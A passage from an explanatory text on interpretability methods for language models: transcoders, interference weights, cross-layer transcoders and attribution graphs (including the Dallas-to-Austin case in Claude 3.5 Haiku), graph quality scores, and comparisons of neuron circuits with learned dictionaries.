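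A large weight has no effect if the earlier feature is never active at the right time, so the ranking by weight can differ from the ranking by contribution on real text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda checked this for two later features in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (2024), a post that preceded their paper. They compared the ten earlier features with the largest weights with the ten that contributed most on average over a dataset. The two lists shared six features in the first case and three in the second. Among the top 50, the overlap was 44 percent and 14 percent. They describe the weights as a decent estimator of the average contributions, which seems fair for the first case but generous for the second.

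Some large weights are noise from superposition. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why these have to occur. When features share dimensions, their directions overlap, and so do the weights between them. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees to each other, the directions for "French" and "legal text" have a dot product of −0.5. A later feature that reads the "French" direction therefore gets a weight of −0.5 from "legal text", even if the model has no use for that connection.

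Olah and colleagues think that such interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a model in general rather than one example at a time. They write that Anthropic's attribution graphs, which explain one prompt each, were largely a way to avoid the problem. Only the active features matter on a single prompt, so most of the spurious weights can be ignored. This somewhat weakens the case for transcoders, because their main appeal is that they give weights that hold for every input, and some of the researchers who use them most prefer not to rely on those weights without a prompt.

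A small experiment shows how misleading the weights can be. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, in which the researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term. They measured how much individual weights affect the model's output and, for some weights, whether that effect improves or worsens predictions. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

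In another example, a transcoder feature is strongly active only on newlines and weakly active on some other whitespace tokens. Its weight from the newline token is positive but weak, like many others, and its most negative weights come from those same whitespace tokens. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these explain nothing because a second path through attention almost cancels their variation. A de-embedding of this feature would have suggested nearly the opposite of how it behaves.

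Other features are easy to interpret. One that responds to Chinese text has its largest output weights on pieces of Chinese characters and on the East Asian full stop, and those weights do help the model. The researchers could also remove the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on the output while increasing the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss). But they chose which weights to remove by measuring each weight's effect over about 537 million tokens of text, and a weight's size alone would have been a poor predictor of that effect.

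Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried to get reliable descriptions of features from weights with much less data. Their method, WeightLens, considers only weights that are far larger than the rest. It collects the tokens with the highest de-embedding scores and adds the tokens that describe strongly connected earlier features. It then runs the model on each candidate token by itself and includes in the description only those that activate the feature.

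The last step matters because a feature's connections to other features can be informative when its direct connections to tokens are not. For example, a feature for the word "all" in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B has "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente" as the highest tokens in its de-embedding, but none of them activates it. The feature has a very strong weight from a layer 18 feature whose de-embedding starts with "All", "all" and "ALL".

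WeightLens found a validated description for 58.8 percent of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. These descriptions were about as good as those a language model writes from texts that activate the features. Many of the remaining features depend on context, especially in the middle layers. One such feature in Gemma responds to plotting commands in Python code. It has a strong weight from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word activates it without the surrounding code. WeightLens therefore discards the connection, although it is probably meaningful.

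### Tracing a feature back to its causes

For features that depend on context, Dunefsky and colleagues combine the weights with activations on particular inputs. They start from a later feature, compute the contributions from every transcoder feature in the earlier layers, at every token, and through attention heads, and keep the k largest. They repeat the calculation for each of these k features, using its encoder vector as the target. This gives up to k² longer paths, and they again keep only the k most important. Once the paths are long enough, the researchers merge them into a graph and add nodes for whatever the paths leave out.

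An SAE on the MLP layer's output doesn't allow the second step. It can show which of its features drive a later one, but the encoder vectors of those features apply to the layer's output, so tracing further back means going through the layer's neurons. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector that applies to the MLP layer's input and a decoder vector that writes to its output, so the search can continue with another dot product. Ameisen and colleagues later used the same property to trace whole predictions with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers.

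Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether such graphs are informative by choosing a transcoder feature and trying to work out what activates it. They could look at de-embeddings, weights, and which features contributed on a given input, but never at that input's tokens. Researchers usually read the texts that activate a feature most and look for a pattern. Reading the texts first can lead them to see what they expect in a graph, and the blind rules prevent that.

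One of the features was number 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On the first input they examined, it was active at token 37, and the search returned these contributions:

| Token | What contributed | What the weights suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Two layer 0 features, and a layer 6 feature that they drive | The token is a semicolon |
| 36 | A layer 0 feature whose top tokens are "1973", "1971" and similar | The token is a year |
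| 35 | A layer 6 feature whose strongest inputs are two layer 0 features for Slavic and English surnames | The token completes a surname |
| 31 | A layer 0 feature whose top token is an opening parenthesis | A parenthesis opens here |

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature responds to semicolons between citations in parentheses, as in "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". A second input gave a similar result, plus a small contribution from a feature whose top tokens include "Retrieved" and "Springer". When they then looked at the texts, they found the strongest activations on semicolons in academic citations and some weaker ones on semicolons in other parentheses. Their hypothesis was right about the main behaviour but slightly too narrow, perhaps because they had only analysed inputs on which the feature was highly active.

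In another blind study, of a feature that responds to economic statistics, the hypothesis was wrong. In a third, of a feature active mostly on the word "caught", the search missed some of what the model was computing. Because the search keeps only the largest contributions at each step, it can miss a cause that works through many small ones. The blind studies test only whether the graph leads to a correct description of when the feature is active, so a transcoder could pass even if GPT-2 detects citations by steps other than those in the graph.

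Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated a similar analysis and found features that are hard to interpret from their activating text alone, but that attribution helped explain. A feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is active on names of many unrelated things. When they kept only the earlier tokens that contributed through attention heads, they found that the text had already mentioned the thing or marked it with a word such as "the", "this" or "former". Another feature, in layer 21, is active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to promote phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

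Golimblevskaia and colleagues had less success changing the model's behaviour through single features. They increased, reversed or removed a feature's activation, and a language model judged whether the described concept became more or less frequent in the output. The scores were low in nearly all layers, whichever method produced the description. They attribute this to redundancy in the model, since one feature of one MLP layer adds only a little to the residual stream, and suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits. A correct description of what activates a feature is therefore little evidence that the feature matters for a decision.

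### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder features with neurons on a task where the output is easy to score. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1737 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small mostly predicts two-digit endings above 37. Other researchers had already found that neurons in the model's late MLP layers produce much of this behavior.

Dunefsky and colleagues examined two sets of scores together for the transcoder features whose activations varied most with the start year. A de-embedding shows which start years activate a feature, and the dot products of its decoder vector with the model's output weights show which end years it promotes. A feature that performs part of the year comparison should respond to start years up to some point and promote end years after that point, and researchers can check both patterns from the weights.

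They then kept only the k most important features of one late MLP layer, set the others to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to valid end years than to invalid ones. They did the same with the layer's neurons. The transcoder features performed better with fewer than 24 units, but the neurons matched and then outperformed them as the number of units increased.

Some crossover like this is expected, because keeping all the neurons reproduces the original layer, while keeping all the features reproduces only the transcoder's approximation of it. At least on this task and in this layer, features are the better choice for short explanations, which are the ones people can read.

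But the approximation error was uneven across features. Dunefsky and colleagues found that including one particular feature made the transcoder perform worse. That feature ranked among the important ones, so a graph built from the transcoder would show it as part of how GPT-2 compares years. The original layer did the task better without any such unit, so the feature may well be an error in the transcoder rather than in the model.

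## Tracing a whole decision through a replacement model

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to work out what activates a single feature. Explaining a model's whole output requires a transcoder at every MLP layer, and errors in the early transcoders affect the inputs to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues developed a way to handle these errors one prompt at a time. Their method produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly the features active on a prompt and whose edges give each feature's contribution to later features and to the predicted token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

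### Features that write to several layers

An ordinary transcoder can write only to the output of its own layer. If a model strengthens the same piece of information in ten layers, each of the ten transcoders needs a feature for it, and the graph contains a chain of ten near-copies. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant to avoid this. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. The feature activations at layer l and the reconstructed MLP output are

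zˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} zᵏ

where xˡ is the residual stream that the layer reads. Training covers all layers together and minimises

L = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢˡ‖ zᵢˡ)

Here yˡ is the true MLP output, c is a constant, and dᵢˡ is all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so any strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, regardless of its exact strength. The penalty therefore approximates a count of the active features, and it pushes strong activations down less than a plain sum would. Multiplying by the length of dᵢˡ prevents the network from lowering the penalty by halving its activations and doubling its decoder vectors.

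Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 88 features active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, while the largest for Haiku had 235 active features and an error of about 21.7 percent. CLTs take a lot of compute to train because of their extra decoder vectors. For the open model Gemma 2 9B, they estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip.

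### A copy that is exact on one prompt

A replacement model is the original model with the CLT substituted for all the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's for half of these tokens. Errors build up from layer to layer, and features in later layers receive vectors unlike any in their training data.

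The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor basis for explaining the original's decisions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the MLP output and its reconstruction at every layer and token. They then add these differences back as constants, called error nodes. Like Dunefsky and colleagues, they also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values.

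The resulting exact match on that prompt is not evidence of the CLT's quality, because a CLT that always output zero would also match, with its error nodes containing the entire MLP outputs.

Fixing these quantities makes the interactions between features linear. Each MLP output is now a sum of fixed decoder vectors, scaled by the feature activations, plus a constant error. An attention head with a fixed pattern only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices, and normalisation with a fixed scale only multiplies by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

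A(s→t) = z_s Σₗ (d_sˡ · J fₜ)

where fₜ is the later feature's encoder vector and J is the fixed linear map between the two places, including the frozen attention. The sum runs over the layers to which s writes before t reads. With ordinary transcoders it has a single term, and the formula becomes the one that Golimblevskaia and colleagues use. Added together, the contributions into a feature equal its pre-activation exactly.

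### Computing and pruning the graph

A graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes, and the candidate output tokens. Embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges. To find all the edges into one feature, the software places the feature's encoder vector at the point where the feature reads the residual stream and runs one backward pass through the linearised model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used ordinary transcoders to apply the method to open Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They limited each trace to the 7,500 most influential features, and tracing a prompt took between a few seconds and two minutes.

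Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure influence along paths of any length. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If Â is the resulting matrix, the total influence of every node on every other is

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and the entry B(t, s) is the sum of the strengths of all paths from s to t. Ameisen and colleagues keep enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then keep the edges that account for 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500.

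### How much of the graph runs through features

Since the match with the original is guaranteed, what matters is how much of it comes from features and how much from errors. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this, and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the formulas for an output token t:

replacement score = Σₑ B(t, e), summed over the token embeddings e

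completeness score = Σᵥ B(t, v) fᵥ / Σᵥ B(t, v)

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. In the completeness score, v runs over the features and the output, which has weight 1, and fᵥ is the share of v's input that comes from features and embeddings. This score gives partial credit to a node whose input is mostly explained.

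Suppose a feature receives 3 from an embedding and 1 from an error node. The output receives 6 from this feature, 2 directly from the embedding, and −2 from another error node. After rescaling, the feature gets 0.75 of its input from the embedding, and the output gets 0.6 from the feature, 0.2 from the embedding and 0.2 from the error. The replacement score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 1.6 = 0.78.

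For one example prompt on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders, each with 10 million features in total. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

Path length can explain this pattern. A path counts towards the replacement score only if no error enters at any step, so if 80 percent of each node's input is free of errors, about 0.8ⁿ remains free of errors over a path of n steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. Combined with the completeness scores, these lengths predict replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40. These predictions are close to the measured scores, though partly by luck, because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. Still, the match suggests that ordinary transcoders are hardly worse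 at each step and score lower mainly because they need more steps. A CLT would also score higher if it shortened paths by skipping steps that the original model takes.

Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from ordinary to cross-layer transcoders improved the graphs more than any other change, on average over their test prompts. They also found both kinds of transcoder substantially better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability than plain neurons with weak activations set to zero. In newer tests by Shabalin and Piotrowski, with 10 to 100 active units, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than those made with TopK transcoders.

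Researchers from several laboratories have since repeated the comparison of transcoders. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025) reports that CLTs also got higher replacement scores than ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters. It describes ordinary transcoders as worse, but not dramatically so.

The scores use absolute values, so two features that contribute +3 and −2 count as 5 units of influence. If the CLT misses both, their contributions end up in the same error node and count as only 1. Splitting a vector into many features can therefore raise the scores without explaining more of the model's output.

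Pruning also lowers completeness, because the pruned nodes count as errors. On one prompt about an acronym, keeping 95 percent of the influence left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, while the default of 80 percent left 55 nodes with 0.70. *The Circuits Research Landscape* recommends training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, and pruning the rest.

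### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences. Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph, labelled its features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, and grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, the "Texas" group includes a feature that is active on text about law and government in Texas, but only its connection to Texas matters here.

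In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group called "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin", and all three promote the answer. "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut operate in parallel.

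The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

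They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a corresponding group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to give the capital of California. The test doesn't show how much the two-step route contributed to the original answer, though, because the shortcut was also active.

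Only some of the effects in these experiments are independent evidence. The researchers change a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, hold those outputs fixed, and let the model run the remaining layers. Within the fixed layers, a direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same arithmetic as the graph and would appear even if the graph were wrong about the model. Only indirect effects after those layers can contradict the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

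They also suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. If the "Texas" features contained everything the model represents about Texas at that point, setting them to zero should be enough.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs on 20 prompts by switching off every feature in turn and measuring how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, although the guaranteed direct effects probably account for some of that.

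Hanna and Ameisen came closer to isolating an intermediate step. Given a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the profession. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" are already active at this point, and in the graph they lead to features that promote "an". Across 458 such descriptions, setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five often corrected the choice. Multiplying the same number of random features didn't help.

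They then repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed, and the effects became much weaker. The planned word therefore influences the article largely through other features, as the graph shows. Changing these features had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", the more common answer. In a Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", the method found few features for the planned word, and changing them had little effect.

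### Where the graphs fall short

The Dallas graph was chosen from among the successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding a graph often took them one or two hours, not counting the tests.

Some failures come from the frozen attention patterns, the gap that QK attribution is meant to fill. Even a graph that looks complete may be missing part of the mechanism. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting which tokens attention heads attend to.

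Error nodes can also hide what caused a decision. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not tell what had activated the refusal features. A CLT is likely to reconstruct worst on unusual inputs like this one, which someone checking a model for safety would also want to understand.

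Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the reason they are inactive explains the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default until a familiar name switches them off. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what suppressed these features, but the graph contains only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

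Finally, each graph explains a model's behavior on one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* compares a graph to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds two numbers in general.

These gaps make positive findings more informative than negative ones. If a graph contains a suspicious path and an intervention confirms it, researchers have learned something about the model. If they find no such path, one may still run through the error nodes, the attention patterns or the inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. They call the method a stepping stone and don't expect CLTs to be the best tool in the long run.

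### Open implementations and newer work

Anthropic did not release its training code, and CLTs were at first hard for others to train. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides an open library for training CLTs, describing their features automatically, and building attribution graphs. The team used it to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips.

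Zhuo and colleagues changed how a CLT chooses its active features. With JumpReLU, the penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly, so reaching a target can take several training runs. A TopK rule sets the number exactly, but giving every layer the same number wastes some of them, because the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct than the first few. Their Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all layers together for each token and keeps the top 360. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 16 received about 14 of these on average and the last layer fewer than one.

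The table gives the reported scores. All rows except the second are CLTs, including the one that applies TopK within each layer.

| Source | Model | Substitute for the MLP layers | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | 18-layer research model | CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | 18-layer research model | Ordinary transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |
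| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 100 prompts | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, JumpReLU | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 100 prompts | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, TopK within each layer | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 100 prompts | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Cross-Layer TopK | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The models, prompts and numbers of active features differ between sources, so only rows from the same source are comparable. In the Qwen3 results, the JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction, with an FVU of 0.32 compared with 0.28 for TopK within each layer, but a higher replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to its larger number of active features (452 instead of 360), which gives influence more paths through the graph. One would expect this kind of advantage from a score that adds up absolute values.

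Cross-Layer TopK did better than both with only 360 active features, so this explanation doesn't apply to its gain. But ranking features from all layers together complicates attribution, because whether a feature in layer 3 is active can depend on how strongly features in layer 30 respond. In the language model, nothing in layer 30 can affect layer 3 on the same token. If researchers change a late feature and recompute the ranking, an early feature may switch on or off through an effect that doesn't exist in the language model.

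Better reconstruction and better scores don't always go together. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports further training a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies both scores to graphs of SAE features for whole conversations, and its best-scoring SAE reconstructs individual tokens slightly worse than a standard one. Draye and colleagues tried to train for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable.

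Other work makes the graphs easier to use or extends them to new tasks. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features into supernodes with less manual work. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) computes a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural differences between correct and faulty steps. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* and *DifFRACT* apply the method to models that read or generate images.

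Attention remains frozen in *CLT-Forge*, and Draye and colleagues call attributions for it an important next step. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further until most of its attention connections are inactive. About a sixteenth as many token pairs and less than a third as many heads then account for 90 percent of the attention-mediated influence between features. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model, which may reach its decisions differently from the original GPT-2.

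## The case for neurons without a learned dictionary

SAEs and transcoders leave errors, and the error nodes that represent them can hide the cause of a decision. Attributions to a model's own neurons need no error term, because the output of an MLP layer is exactly the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each scaled by the neuron's activation, plus a constant in some models. These attributions also require no extra training.

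Researchers turned away from neurons because many are polysemantic, and Ameisen and colleagues give this as their reason for using transcoders. But they also found that neurons are easier to interpret the more strongly they are active, and they write that neurons could replace transcoders in their graphs and still give useful insights. Several groups have since tested how much a learned dictionary, the set of features in an SAE or transcoder, adds to what neurons already provide.

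### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Marks and colleagues treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its "neurons". Arora and colleagues use the activations inside the layer, before the second matrix mixes them. On the same subject-verb agreement task, in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. Marks and colleagues had found a gap of about that size between neuron circuits and feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B.

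Neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes and can be noisy in deep models, while RelP takes one pass. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two inputs by a slope, but it computes the slope in a linearised copy of the model. The copy fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scales, as an attribution graph does, and also fixes part of each neuron.

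Llama and most other recent models have gated MLP layers, in which every neuron has two input vectors. Its activation is

a = σ(g) u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

The function σ is a smooth version of ReLU, and we can write σ(g) as g times a factor s between 0 and 1. RelP holds s constant, so the activation s g u is a product of g and u, which both depend on x. If s = 1, g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 6, but multiplying the slope by the input counts the 6 once through g and once through u, which gives 12. RelP therefore halves the slope at each such product, which keeps the total attribution the same from one layer to the next.

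About 200 neurons chosen with RelP were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP uses a linearised copy of the model only to help choose the neurons, and the scores come from the original model. Circuits of SAE features did about as well at similar sizes, but they could include error terms. Results on Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar. All these circuits cover only the MLP layers and leave the attention heads running as usual, so 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

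Tracing the connections between neurons is harder than listing the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8, far more than anyone could read.

They also repeated the Dallas example with neurons, in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. RelP selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these that had particularly meaningful descriptions written by a language model. The 23 fall into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The match is weak evidence by itself, since they knew which groups to look for and chose fewer than one neuron in ten. The interventions are more convincing. Changing the strength of a group altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals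 of other states.

Scaling the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this kind. Other neurons fit their groups less neatly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

### How readable neurons are

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated neurons with tests designed for SAEs. The table gives some of their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a few selected units and measures how accurately it recognises a property of a text, such as its sentiment. For the last column, one of the researchers looked at 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from.

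| Units | Interpretability score | Sparse probing accuracy | Interpretable to a person, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 15 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 27 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 14 |
| Only the most active neurons (ten per token in the automated tests) | 0.772 | 0.768 | 18 |
| Neurons of a randomly initialised model | 0.679 | 0.798 | not rated |

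Keeping only the ten most active neurons nearly eliminates the difference in interpretability score. The person found transcoder features the easiest to interpret, although 16 of the 27 respond to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

Sparse probing looks like a poor guide to what the units represent, because an untrained layer scored higher than the ten most active neurons of the trained one. Shabalin and Piotrowski reached a similar conclusion by checking what the selected units respond to. They split each neuron into two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, since u can have either sign. On 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron unit did at least as well as the best single transcoder feature in all eight models they compared. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the mean AUC was 0.851 for neurons and 0.780 for the transcoder. (AUC is the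 chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security". The classifier had to distinguish the phrase from texts with only one of the two words in that position. Transcoders did better here, but neurons still reached a mean AUC of 0.988. They also looked up the text that activates each selected unit most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons.

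A neuron can therefore carry information about a phrase without standing for it, and a researcher could not learn from an attribution to that neuron that the phrase mattered. But how much a transcoder helps depends on its training. In Qwen 3 4B, the match rate was 21.7 percent for a transcoder trained so that the first part of its feature list also works alone, and 2.6 percent for an ordinary TopK transcoder.

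Neurons are also polysemantic outside their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts for each of two units and asked it which unit another text belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the texts were the most strongly activating ones, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole range of activations.

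One of their examples shows how a transcoder can help. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three relevant neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", one to colour words in general, and one to words that sound like "red", including "teddy". A TopK transcoder has two features here whose strongest activations are all on "red". Their output vectors are roughly weighted sums of a few neurons' output vectors, with the red-and-transparent neuron and the colour neuron weighted most. With a neuron graph, the researcher would have to notice that these neurons have "red" in common.

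### Replacing a layer with its own strongest neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also treat the MLP layer itself as a narrow transcoder. For each token, they keep the k neurons with the largest absolute activations, set the rest to zero, and apply the layer's second matrix as usual. They recommend a k of about 64.

Without further changes, this works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the FVU is above 1, so the result is a worse reconstruction than always guessing the average vector. They therefore add a linear correction,

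ŷ = W y + b

where y is the output of the remaining neurons and W is a square matrix, the same for all tokens, that starts as the identity. They train W and b to lower both the FVU and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The KL divergence then falls below that of transcoders in every model they tested, while the FVU of this version stays higher. More elaborate corrections lower the FVU further but don't improve the KL divergence. From this they infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour.

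I think this comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the correction is trained directly on the KL divergence, whereas transcoder training normally optimizes only reconstruction and sparsity. Further training on the model's predictions also lowered the KL divergence of GPT-2 transcoders, so a fair test would give the transcoders the same correction. The corrected neurons also involve some learning, because multiplying by W changes every neuron's output vector.

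The result still shows that a few dozen neurons per layer contain much of what the model needs for its predictions. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders at this, but they tested neurons without a trained correction.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for the same prompts from neurons and from transcoders, many of the nodes seemed to be the same. To count such cases, they compare weights. A transcoder feature has one input direction, whereas a gated neuron has two, so they first need a single direction for the neuron. When g is large, the slope of the neuron's activation with respect to x is approximately

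u w_gate + g w_up

If g and u are both 3, this is 3 (w_up + w_gate). If g is 3 and u is −3, it is 3 (w_up − w_gate). These two directions serve as the neuron's encoder vectors, one for each sign of its activation. A transcoder feature is a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors both have high cosine similarity to the corresponding vectors of a single neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment.

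In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up between 14 and 59 percent of active features in the later half of the layers, using a threshold of 0.7. The share was more than half in seven of the 13. With a threshold of 0.6, it reached 82.8 percent at one layer of Gemma 3 27B. The claim that about half of late-layer activity comes from neuron features is fair for many transcoders, but it depends on the threshold and doesn't hold for all of them.

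Ye and colleagues seem to contradict this. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the output vectors of 66 percent of transcoder features had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron's output vector, and only 3.2 percent had a similarity above 0.9 with any neuron's. But they counted every feature once, regardless of how often it is active. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 7.2 percent of the dictionary in the later layers but 53 percent of the active features, because each is active much more often than other features.

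Neuron features are not exact copies of their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature is active only on tokens where its neuron is also active, and on about a third of those.

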